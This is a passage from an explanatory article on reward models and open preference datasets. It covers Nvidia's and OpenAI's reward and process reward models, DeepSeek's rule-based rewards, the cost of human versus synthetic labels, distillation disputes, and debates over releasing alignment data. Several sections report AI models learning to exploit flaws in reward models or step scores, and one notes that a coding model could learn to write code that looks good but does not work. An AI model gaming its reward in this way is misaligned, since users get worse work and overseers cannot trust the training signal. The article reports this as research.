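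Nvidia then used its best reward model to train Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct further with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. Llama generated four answers to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracted the average score of the other three answers from each answer's score. If the scores were 3, 1, 1 and 1, the training signal would be +2 for the first answer and −0.67 for each of the others.

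Nvidia also ran DPO directly on the preference pairs, which allows a comparison between the judge and the data:

| Training | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Average answer, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct) | 55.7 | 38.1 | 1,729 |
| DPO on the pairs (best version) | 52.9 | 41.0 | 1,515 |
| PPO with the reward model | 58.6 | 43.8 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE with the reward model | 85.0 | 57.6 | 2,200 |

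On Arena Hard, DPO did not improve the assistant's score, while REINFORCE with the reward model raised it above GPT-4o's 79.3. Here, a reward model that could score the assistant's newest answers helped far more than the preference pairs alone, at least with the right algorithm. GPT-4 Turbo judged these tests, and the winning answers were 27% longer than the original model's, so some of the gain may reflect style. The length-adjusted score also rose by nearly 20 points, which suggests that length does not explain the whole gain.

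All of these tests measure helpfulness. By the measures used for the other releases, Nvidia's reward model is a strong example of a method for training a better assistant, but these results include no measured safety gain.

In the earlier case of Starling, the developers trained a reward model on GPT-4's rankings, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter chat model. As with Nvidia, the same team made both models. These cases show that a reward model can be very useful to its maker, but they are weaker evidence of how useful it is to an outsider who downloads it.

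### When a better judge doesn't make a better assistant

Developers consult leaderboards to choose a reward model, so it matters whether the scores predict the quality of the resulting assistant. In one of two tests of this, Malik and colleagues had an assistant write 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, then selected the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the selected answers.

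When 17 reward models were used to train Tülu 3 8B with PPO, very poor reward models produced poor assistants, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 led to about the same result. Ivison and colleagues had similarly found that better reward models barely improved Tülu 2.

A reward model's origin mattered more than its benchmark score. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve Tülu 3, even when they scored near the top of the benchmark and even though both models derive from the same pretrained Llama model. Results were also worse when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own reward model using the recipe of a top one, instead of using its published weights. That recipe includes the preference data, so releasing only the weights leaves out what later developers are most likely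 to need.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between the top reward models' scores on the first RewardBench and the results of RLHF.

Nvidia's later experiments with Llama 3.3 70B are a striking example. Wang and colleagues trained it against three reward models, which they had also scored on RM-Bench, a harder test in which the wrong answer is often longer or more neatly formatted than the right one:

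| Reward model | RM-Bench | Arena Hard after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 62.4 |
| Multilingual version | 82.4 | 69.8 |
| English version | 79.9 | 87.0 |
| The older model behind Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct | 70.7 | 80.7 |

The most accurate reward model produced the smallest improvement. This may be because it was less sensitive to length than the English version, while the language model that judges Arena Hard may give longer answers higher scores.

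### Biases that come with the weights

These models have several biases, including length and formatting. When the wrong answer was already longer than the right one, adding headings, bold text and lists to it lowered the accuracy of Nvidia's English reward model from 59.8% to 54.9%, close to chance.

Instructions to annotators can also create a bias that is reasonable in one setting but harmful in another. Nvidia asked its programmers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their judgements was right on 94% of RM-Bench's easy pairs, where the better answer also looks better, but on 52.2% of the hard pairs, where the worse answer looks better. A coding assistant trained with such a model could learn to write well-commented code that doesn't work.

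Nvidia published its guidelines and its data, so a careful user could find this out before training. Nvidia could trace the Skywork model's apparent bias toward GPT-4's preferences only because Skywork had listed its sources. A developer who trains an assistant against that model may give it GPT-4's preferences without ever having used GPT-4.

### Scoring each step: PRM800K

The reward models described above score a finished answer. OpenAI collected PRM800K to train a *process reward model*, which scores each step of an answer. The labels cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

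In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2024; first posted by OpenAI in 2023), annotators marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first error. Because human labeling is expensive, the team mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model scored highly but that reached a wrong answer. In a smaller simulation, selecting solutions this way made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

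The score for a whole solution is the probability that every step is right, which is the product of the steps' probabilities. For the equation 3x + 5 = 20, a model might give the step 3x = 15 a probability of 0.99 and the wrong conclusion x = 12 a probability of 0.05, so the solution scores about 0.05. If the last step is instead x = 5, with a probability of 0.98, the solution scores about 0.97.

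The researchers had a model based on GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, then compared three ways of choosing an answer. The process reward model's choice was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. On recent school and competition exams in maths and science, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%, respectively.

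Because the two reward models had been trained on different solutions, the team ran a fairer comparison with small models and identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human annotators. Step labels again gave better results. Lightman and colleagues showed that step labels help select a good solution, but they did not train the model that wrote the solutions against these scores. Selection is a less demanding use of a reward model than reinforcement learning, because the solver is not trained on the scores and so cannot adapt to the reward model's weaknesses.

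OpenAI released the labels but not its reward models. Alibaba's Qwen team was among those who built on the data. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared it with two cheaper sources of step labels. One was another language model's verdict on each step. The other was trial and error: a model continues the solution eight times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each:

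| Source of step labels | Solutions | Finding the first error (F1) | Accuracy when picking the best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| A language model's verdicts | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Trial and error | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

The human labels were clearly the best for finding mistakes, despite being the smallest set. Labeling steps by trial and error is noisy because a model can recover from a bad step by luck. When picking the best of eight solutions, none of the reward models trained on the three sets of labels beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. The test counts any correct final answer, even one reached through faulty reasoning, so it favors a reward model that overlooks such faults.

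After a comparison with OpenAI's PRM800K data showed problems with the machine-generated labels, the Qwen team kept only the solutions on which both machine methods agreed about where the error was. A model trained on these solutions scored 73.5 at finding errors and 67.6 at picking solutions, well ahead of the one trained on PRM800K. The team released the new model and a larger version.

OpenAI's method of checking reasoning step by step has spread further than its data. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits OpenAI's researchers with showing that the method improves mathematical reasoning, and extends it to assistants that look up documents, where each step must be logically sound and supported by the text. *BioPRM* (2026) applies it to laboratory protocols in biology, with new labels for each step. Labels on algebra are of little use for either task. As with Anthropic's paper and the HH data, most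 of this later influence comes from OpenAI's paper rather than the data.

### Why DeepSeek let a program keep score

The most influential open recipe for reasoning in 2025 used no learned reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with rewards from simple rules. A program compared the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or ran the model's code against tests. A second rule checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers.

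The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), converted each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

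R1-Zero's accuracy on a competition for strong high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training that used no human or AI preferences. DeepSeek had avoided learned reward models for reasoning, including process reward models, because it had seen assistants exploit flaws in the reward models during large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have taken more resources.

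*VeriGate* (2026) similarly warns that a model trained directly on step scores can exploit quirks in them without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models bring back the opacity that checkable rewards had removed. Step scores look more useful for choosing among solutions, as OpenAI used them, than as the main training target.

DeepSeek still needed learned reward models for the finished R1, because no program can check whether advice is helpful or a story is engaging. It trained one for helpfulness and another for safety. For the helpfulness model, it had its V3 model judge each pair of answers four times, kept only the pairs with a clear preference, and balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers to limit bias toward longer ones. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps,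 because it found that R1 learned to exploit them when they were used for longer.

DeepSeek's safety model was closer to Peking University's approach than to Anthropic's. DeepSeek trained it on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe rather than compared with another. The safety model scored both the assistant's reasoning and the final summary, whereas the helpfulness model scored only the summary.

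Open post-training in 2026 still largely follows this division of labour. Programs score maths and code, and learned judges cover much of what programs can't check, including harm. Open reward models are also used outside RLHF. Djuhera's group used one to filter preference data for UltraMix, and researchers testing new training methods on the HH prompts have used them to grade the results. Nvidia has trained reward models that write a critique before giving a score. Averaging 32 such scores raised the best model's RM-Bench result from 84.2 to 85.5, but even one critique can take more than 100 times as much compute as an ordinary score without a critique, which makes these models impractical for most reinforcement learning.

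## What developers would have used without the releases

Meta paid nothing for Anthropic's preference pairs, but their value to Meta depends on what it would have done without them. *Replaceability* is how easily a developer could have got the same result another way. A practical measure is how much time and money a release saved its recipient. The less it saved, the more replaceable it was.

The alternatives to released data depended on the date and the developer's resources. A new human comparison cost about a dollar in 2022, while a language model could produce a comparison for about a cent in 2026. Without the HH data, a company that already had annotators would have lost a few weeks, but a university group with no budget for labels might have dropped the project.

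### Forum votes

Votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange were the oldest free substitute, and they ranked over a million pairs of responses. Used only as preference pairs, these could do roughly what the HH data did. In tests by Ivison and colleagues, the Stack Exchange pairs improved Tülu 2 almost as much as the HH data did.

The preferred posts are much worse as answers to imitate. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) ran SFT on the preferred comments in Stanford's Reddit data, then DPO on the pairs. All three base models ended up worse than before this training, even though the researchers had limited the data to four question-and-answer forums, one pair per post, and pairs in which one comment had scored more than twice as high as the other. They suspect that Reddit scores reward humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, and that SFT taught the models to write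 like forum users.

The reward model trained on Reddit votes did poorly on the harmlessness half of the HH data, which showed that forum votes could not replace it. A developer without that half would have had to pay someone to judge harm.

### Hired annotators

Banerjee and colleagues derive a price for human labels from Anthropic's red-teaming project. Anthropic paid its crowdworkers at least $60,000, or $1.30 to $1.55 per sample, depending on how one counts the samples. At $1.30 each, the 166,353 Anthropic pairs that Meta used would cost about $216,000 to replace, and Meta's own 1,418,091 pairs would cost about $1.8 million.

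The estimate of $1.30 per comparison could be too high or too low. The $60,000 covered conversations, each of which can produce several comparisons, so a single comparison may have cost less. But the $60,000 excludes engineering and computing, which Anthropic thought had raised the total cost at least tenfold.

Outside estimates of what Meta paid are mostly higher. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, a July 2023 post in Lambert's newsletter, estimates that Meta's preference data cost about $8 million. Lambert had first estimated $20 million or more, then noticed an error in the count of prompts and conversation turns. A later Interconnects post raised the figure to $10–20 million or more. Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* gives a general price of $5 to $20 per human preference. The blog post *The Economics of Alignment* assumes a lower price of $0.30 to $0.67.

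Here is what each price implies for the two sets of pairs:

| Basis for the price | Price per pair | Anthropic's pairs | Meta's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economics of Alignment*, low | $0.30 | $50,000 | $430,000 |
| *The Economics of Alignment*, high | $0.67 | $111,000 | $950,000 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, human labels | $1.30 | $216,000 | $1.8 million |
| Interconnects, $8 million for Meta's data | $5.64 | $940,000 | $8 million |
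| Interconnects, top of the general range | $20 | $3.3 million | $28 million |
| Banerjee and colleagues, synthetic labels in 2026 | $0.0102 | $1,700 | $14,500 |

The cost estimates for human labels differ by a factor of more than 60, so nobody outside Meta knows what it paid. The ratio between the last two columns is more reliable because it is the same at any price per label. By that ratio, replacing Anthropic's pairs one for one would have added about 12% to what Meta spent on its own. The true figure is probably lower, since Anthropic's conversations are much shorter than Meta's and would have taken less time to label.

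The time saved was also limited. Meta's annotators delivered their comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, about one and a half times as many as Anthropic contributed. Meta's running total passed Anthropic's contribution in the sixth week, so the HH data saved Meta at most six weeks of labelling. It probably saved less, because Gao and colleagues' reward models began to work at around 2,000 comparisons, and Meta had more than that after one week.

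Smaller buyers can't count on getting labels this quickly. Lambert describes a small contract as costing about $500,000, with data delivered over six weeks and visible improvement hoped for by the fourth or fifth. That buys 25,000 to 100,000 pairs at $5 to $20 each, well short of the HH data. Vendors favour large or famous customers, and some have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal action. According to Interconnects, even Hugging Face tried a small paid contract and failed. Released data let buyers like these avoid such problems as well as the expense.

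### Copying a commercial model's answers

By early 2023 a small developer could avoid most of this by training on a commercial chatbot's answers, as Alpaca's and Vicuna's developers did. Training one model, usually a weaker one, on another's outputs is called *distillation*. Alpaca's 52,000 examples cost under $500, compared with the $216,000 above.

A distilled model gets some of the benefit of the original model's preference training, so distillation reduces the need for preference pairs, though it doesn't produce any. The distilled model can also learn to refuse requests, but only if the conversations it is trained on include refusals, which may be why Vicuna was much safer than Alpaca.

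Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, later became routine. Lambert writes that strong models now produce better SFT answers than most people can write at scale, and that developers of open models commonly get their training data from closed ones. Distillation was therefore the main alternative for a developer who wanted a usable assistant quickly. It was less useful for building a reward model, which requires judgements of bad answers as well as good ones.

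### AI feedback

A language model can also supply preference judgements, if it is reliable enough. According to Lambert, models reached that point with GPT-4, released in March 2023; he considers GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 too unreliable. Anthropic had published a method for harmlessness training with AI feedback in December 2022, but it used its own private models, so outsiders who read about the method did not have a comparable judge.

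UltraFeedback, which did so well in Ivison and colleagues' tests, was the first prominent set of synthetic preferences. According to *AIR* (2025), its makers took 63,967 prompts from six sources, collected four answers to each from various commercial and open models, and had GPT-4 score every answer for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Four answers make six pairs per prompt, so the scores could yield about 384,000 comparisons, minus any ties.

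*UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that a reward model trained on these scores alone was on average over 6.3 percentage points more accurate at predicting human preferences than the open reward models of the time. Adding existing open preference data raised its accuracy by another 3 to 4 points. So by October 2023, developers could build a good reward model without the older datasets, though adding them could still improve it.

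UltraFeedback was a very good replacement for the helpful half of the HH data, but none of its four scores measures harm, and training Tülu 2 on it barely changed the model's safety score. A developer who wanted cheap judgements about harm had to write a different rubric and find prompts that would provoke harmful answers.

### One budget, two kinds of data

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic data at equal spending. Most comparisons use equal numbers of pairs, which hides the difference in price. They trained three pretrained open models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO on the pairs. The human data came from HelpSteer3, the HH data or Reddit votes for helpfulness, and from OpenAI's comparisons for summarization. They counted every human pair as costing $1.30, whatever it had originally cost.

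Open-weight models generated the synthetic pairs. An 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 wrote both sides of each conversation, playing a user with a randomly chosen persona and then the assistant, and finished with two alternative replies. Qwen3 32B then compared the two replies 32 times, in random order, and the majority choice became the label. This produced 105,128 helpfulness pairs for $1,068, or $0.0102 each.

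Judging accounted for almost 99% of that cost. At the same token prices, the whole set would have cost under $50 with one vote per pair instead of 32, though the labels would have been noisier.

The researchers used the HH data to make its synthetic substitute. They gave the generator a conversation from HH as a guide to format and length, and discarded synthetic conversations whose lengths were unusual compared with those in HH. They also took their 2,048 helpfulness test prompts from HH, and used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to judge whether each trained model's answer was better than the reply Anthropic's crowdworker had chosen.

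With $1,000, a developer could buy 769 human preference pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. At every budget where the researchers tested both, from $100 to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat every human source. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars. After that, more synthetic data added little and could do damage. At the $1,000 budget, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

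Models trained on human data from HelpSteer3 improved more slowly than those trained on synthetic data, but they kept improving as spending rose. They stayed close to their starting point up to $1,000. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 pairs, they overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

On summarization, human data never did as well as synthetic data. Llama reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human comparisons and 72% with synthetic ones. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% to 20% with 230 human pairs and recovered only at about 6,000. Splitting $13,000 between the two kinds of data generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

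The HH data did worse than HelpSteer3 and better than Reddit votes, even though the test prompts came from the same collection as the HH data. This result deserves some caution because it conflicts with an appendix to the paper, which lists the HH data as used only for evaluation. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that buyers should check how people produced a set of preferences before treating it as a gold standard.

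The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights in each. Larger models might get more from the human data. The AI judge is another weakness, since it may favor the same kinds of answers as the AI that labelled the synthetic pairs. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, it agreed with two of the researchers 72% and 76% of the time, while they agreed with each other 80% of the time. The judge wasn't simply rewarding length, since answers from the models trained on synthetic data averaged 82 tokens, against 288 for those trained on HelpSteer3.

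Even if human labels cost $0.30 a pair, HelpSteer3's 10,000 pairs would have cost $3,000, several times what it cost to reach peak performance with the synthetic data.

The price of synthetic preference data also looks about right. *BridgeAlign* (2026) describes 210,000 synthetic preference samples that took 2,400 GPU-hours to generate with another open Qwen model. That is 41 GPU-seconds per sample, or about 2.3 cents if a GPU rents for $2 an hour.

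Developers can download the HH data for free instead of paying $1.30 per human pair, and a free pair can be worth having even if nobody would pay to replace it. But the experiment limits how much the release can be said to save them. In 2026, a developer without Anthropic's pairs could generate as many for about $1,700 and would probably get a better assistant.

### Meta and a university group

In 2022, a university group that wanted preference pairs for a chatbot could not use GPT-4 to generate them because it was not yet available, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November. The other well-known human comparisons were OpenAI's, which covered summaries and answers to factual questions and also came from safety researchers.

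The group could have afforded a small set of comparisons. At $1.30 each, 2,000 would have cost $2,600 and 10,000 would have cost $13,000. But annotators need answers to compare, and few universities had a chatbot good enough to write them. The HH data included replies from a 52-billion-parameter assistant, which the group couldn't have built. Collecting the same data would have cost perhaps $200,000, which the group didn't have.

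However, few such groups could make much use of the data in 2022, because they also lacked a strong base model. LLaMA came out in February 2023 and UltraFeedback in October. For small developers, the HH data was both useful and hard to replace mainly in the eight months between those releases, when Koala and StableVicuna appeared.

Meta had a base model and a labelling budget, so it depended on the release much less. Interconnects estimates that all of Llama 2's post-training cost $10–20 million, mostly for staff and data, which would make the $216,000 saving about 1–2% of the total. Meta depended on the release somewhat more for harm data, because none of the other open datasets it listed was about harm. But at $1.30 each, the 43,966 harmless pairs would have cost only $57,000.

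Rich developers haven't switched entirely to synthetic data. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that the 2024 revenues of large data-labelling companies were about 3.1 times the cost of the computing used to train that year's leading models. The estimate is rough and covers every kind of labelling, but Lambert reports that leading laboratories treat human preferences as a competitive advantage. They are paying for new judgements of their latest models, which a dataset released in 2022 can't provide.

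### When the terms forbid copying

OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers from training competing models on its models' answers. Lambert's post *Tülu 3* gives this as part of the reason closed laboratories train on their own models' answers instead of GPT-4's. Academics worried about the rule in 2023, but Interconnects describes training on such outputs as common practice by the start of 2025.

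Companies that sell products risk more by using data with legal restrictions. Nvidia rejected several datasets because they contained text from OpenAI's models, and MosaicML chose the HH data partly for its licence.

In 2026 the terms became a political issue. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and says that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

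DeepSeek's share was only about 150,000 exchanges, but in some of them, Anthropic says, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which made Claude a reward model for reinforcement learning. So DeepSeek was getting new AI feedback from the company that had released the HH data four years earlier.

Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms, and argues that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its attributions rest largely on its own records. But OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee, according to Just Security.

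In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called such claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian is right that the whole industry uses distillation, and Anthropic agrees, but the dispute is about whose models a company may copy and how.

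The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a November report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms were also helping to supply training data. Developers who lose access to Claude could therefore still hire annotators or use data vendors.

It is hard to tell how much Chinese developers would lose without distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5 partly to tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic. New American limits on overseas computing took effect at about the same time, so the delays don't show how much effect the blocks had on their own. ByteDance may be better evidence. Stan's *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (2026) reports that the company's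 founder barred researchers from copying rival models and accepted slower progress.

The HH data would be little help to any of these companies today. According to Anthropic, the campaigns mostly targeted coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning, which its crowdworkers rarely covered in 2022.

### Was an MIT licence hard to replace?

In early 2023, a company that wanted to respect everyone's terms had few alternatives to the HH data. Stanford's Reddit data has no formal licence, and the users who wrote the posts own them. OpenAI restricted the use of ChatGPT's answers. Its summarization comparisons had an MIT licence but contained no conversations. Open Assistant's rankings were not released until April. The HH data was therefore harder to replace for such a company than for one less careful about terms, and the harmlessness half was the hardest part to replace.

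A company that was careful about OpenAI's terms could usually have paid for its own data, as Nvidia did when it hired annotators to make HelpSteer and its successors. MosaicML used the HH data to enlarge its SFT set, but LIMA soon showed that a far smaller set could be enough. The licence mattered most to developers who could neither pay for labels nor ignore OpenAI's terms, such as a start-up with a commercial product.

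Permissively licensed data and models are now much easier to find. HelpSteer3's licence allows commercial use with credit, and Qwen3 32B, the judge in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, has an Apache 2.0 licence, which also allows commercial use. A company can run such a judge on its own prompts without using a closed model.

A developer that generates its own preference data still has to check the license of every source it uses. Banerjee and colleagues plan to release their synthetic pairs for non-commercial use only, because the persona collection used to generate the conversations carries that restriction. A company that wanted such data for a product would have to repeat the process with other personas, which would cost about $1,000.

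## The arguments for and against releasing alignment data

Preference pairs are now so cheap to generate that publishing a file of them gives away very little. It gave away more in April 2022, when Bai and colleagues defended the decision in a part of their paper headed "Alignment Data as a Public Good". Their argument has four premises:

- Other people must be able to check safety research, and sharing data is the easiest way to let them.
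- People can use language models for harm, but "no such argument can be made for alignment data".
- If companies come to treat alignment as a commercial moat, an advantage that keeps competitors out, AI as a whole could become less safe.
- Sharing alignment data should be standard practice among researchers, which in 2022 it wasn't.

Bai and colleagues also anticipated that a company might build its alignment data from conversations with customers and then use the customers' privacy as an excuse not to share it. They wanted companies to keep alignment datasets separate from commercial data so that researchers could have a "safety commons".

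### What outsiders could check

The argument that releasing alignment data lets others check it has held up well. Outside groups found mislabelled pairs in the HH data and traced over-refusal to that data, which they couldn't have done from the paper alone.

However, the files were more useful for checking Anthropic's data than its results. Anthropic released neither its assistants nor its reward models, so someone who repeated the training on a small public model and got a worse assistant couldn't tell whether Anthropic had been wrong or the model was too small. Bai and colleagues themselves warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

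Checking research doesn't require releasing the data under an MIT licence. Anthropic could have given researchers the files under an agreement not to build products with them. The Fudan group could still have found the doubtful labels in the data, but MosaicML would have had to get its extra training examples elsewhere. The audit would have mattered less, since much of its interest came from the about 200 models that developers had already trained on the data. The need to check research is therefore a good argument for giving researchers access, but a much weaker one for letting any company build with the data.

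### Can alignment data do harm?

The claim that nobody can use alignment data for harm is the weakest of the four, because anyone can now download a model and train it on the data. A file of comparisons does nothing until someone trains a model on it, but the same is true of training code.

Other parts of the paper contradict the claim. Bai and colleagues describe aligned behaviour as "just another capability" and expect aligned models to be easier to deploy. If they are right, data that teaches this behaviour carries some of the risks of making models more capable, and data that teaches more of it carries more risk. They warn that people could use preference training for censorship, fraud and misinformation, and that companies might combine it with goals such as user engagement and persuasion. They also point out that someone could produce a harmful system by reversing an objective that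 rewards harmlessness, as other researchers once did by accident with a different objective.

Most of these warnings concern the method more than the data. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano, who had led OpenAI's language model alignment team, what would happen if a government copied a published alignment method and added a rule never to contradict Mao Zedong. Christiano agreed that such methods would work for almost any goal. But the government would have to supply the rule, or the judgements to train on, because the judgements Anthropic's crowdworkers provided wouldn't serve this purpose.

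The helpful half of the HH data is a more serious problem for the claim. Anthropic released this half first, so for a time developers could download only the data that, according to Anthropic's own evidence, made models easier to misuse. Few open-weight models in 2022 were good enough for this to matter much.

The helpful half has some use for safety. Anthropic's researchers built a detector that flags requests that look very different from ordinary requests for help. It rejected most strange and harmful requests with few or no harmful examples to train on. A developer with only the helpful half could try this too, though such a filter may also reject harmless but unusual requests.

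In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, objects that the "helpful" half of the "helpful and harmless" goal merged alignment research with capabilities research, and that the "harmless" half merged it with "ideological control". He cites the examples about gender bias and gay marriage in Anthropic's paper. His first point is consistent with the paper's account of alignment as a capability. His second is less fair to the data, since many of the prompts in the harmless half are about crime and violence. But Anthropic never defined harm, so the labels reflect the social views of a fairly small group of American crowdworkers.

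### Moats and the sharing that followed

Some alignment work became part of companies' commercial advantage, including at Anthropic. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which studies how to supervise AI on work that people can't easily judge, wrote in a comment on Ngo's essay that he publishes less than he used to. He said some of the work is too routine to be worth publishing, and some would reveal proprietary details of Anthropic's training. Some also makes the models more valuable, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who want to win the commercial race or who worry about speeding up competitors.

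This is close to what Bai and colleagues feared, but nobody has measured its effect on safety. Nvidia's second guard dataset suggests that it can hinder safety work, since restrictions on existing datasets had made that project more expensive. But secrecy also keeps competitors from learning how to build a better assistant, which would be a safety gain if competition makes AI more dangerous.

The leading laboratories continued to release other kinds of alignment data. OpenAI published PRM800K and the data from its public survey, and Anthropic published its red-team transcripts and a constitution. These releases are useful for research, but none is a large set of the human comparisons used to train a current commercial assistant. Meta, which had benefited from Anthropic's data, didn't release its own comparisons.

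Bai and colleagues wanted alignment data to be released, but the practice took hold mainly at other organizations. Nvidia publishes human preferences, and the Allen Institute publishes most of its training recipe, including its preference pairs. Alignment data is therefore easy to find in 2026, but little of it comes from the laboratories that have the strongest models and know the most about how those models behave.

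Bai and colleagues also proposed that an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise create a high-quality set of preferences, with a wider group of people helping to govern it. They considered this better than leaving these decisions to private companies with a financial interest in the outcome. OpenAI's public survey gave more people a say, but OpenAI still decided what to do with the results.

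### The case that releases speed up AI

The opposing case begins with something Anthropic also believed, that alignment training makes models more useful. From there it goes through five steps:

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Preference training makes models commercially usable | Well supported for good assistants, though SFT alone can produce a usable one |
| Public releases passed this benefit to followers | True of StableVicuna and Llama 2, but the HH data's share of the benefit was probably small |
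| Followers would not soon have had it otherwise | True of some small developers for about eight months in 2023, but Meta saved at most six weeks of labelling |
| Faster followers add to competition and risk | Plausible, but not measured |
| The added risk outweighs the safety gain | Not measured |

The conclusion depends on all five steps, and the effect shrinks at each one. For example, preference training may be essential to the best assistants, but Anthropic's preference pairs may still have made little difference because a developer could get others.

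Ngo gives some evidence for the first premise. He quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, looking back on an early DeepMind assistant: "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". He also cites the finding that people preferred a small InstructGPT model to the far larger GPT-3. He presents this as a win over a model trained with SFT, but OpenAI's headline comparison was with plain GPT-3, so the result shows the value of post-training as a whole. One researcher told Ngo that the result probably overstated the gain because OpenAI had trained the model on its labellers' preferences.

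Faster followers could increase risk in two ways. A leading company that sees a free model catching up with its own may release its next model sooner and test it less. A larger number of capable developers also makes it harder to agree on limits or enforce them. But saving a follower a few weeks doesn't bring the most advanced systems a few weeks closer, because the leaders build those. Followers can speed those systems up only by putting pressure on the leaders, and nobody has shown how much pressure Llama 2 or StableVicuna created.

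Ngo would probably object to judging each release separately. He argues that people who want to improve the world should act as if they were choosing for a much wider group, because others copy them or reason as they do. On this view, the HH data is one of many things that safety researchers gave to the industry, along with OpenAI's comparisons and the papers that explained how to use them. Together, these had a much larger effect than one dataset did. But this approach also raises the estimate of the benefits, since a policy of never publishing would have prevented the audits and guard models too.

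### Christiano and Habryka on RLHF

The best-known argument about acceleration concerns RLHF itself. In January 2023, about two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Christiano publicly defended the RLHF research he had done there between 2017 and 2020. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people rate a model's actions and train it to act in ways they rate highly. This may fail when people can't judge the consequences, but researchers can study that failure much better once the simple version works. More ambitious proposals also use the same parts. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers.

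Christiano thought RLHF research had sped up AI only slightly. He wrote that RLHF wasn't yet very important to companies' income, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have adopted RLHF once it became important. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

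He also argued that avoiding RLHF would create an *overhang*, a store of unused ability. People would underestimate AI for longer, then make faster and more abrupt progress once they noticed the unused ability. On this view, some of the time gained by holding back a technique is lost later.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was about the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

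Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that ordinary people could easily use, and because they hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. The underlying model was also better than GPT-3. He thought SFT on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Habryka doubted this. He argued that RLHF gives developers finer control over a model and makes it easier to stop the model from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

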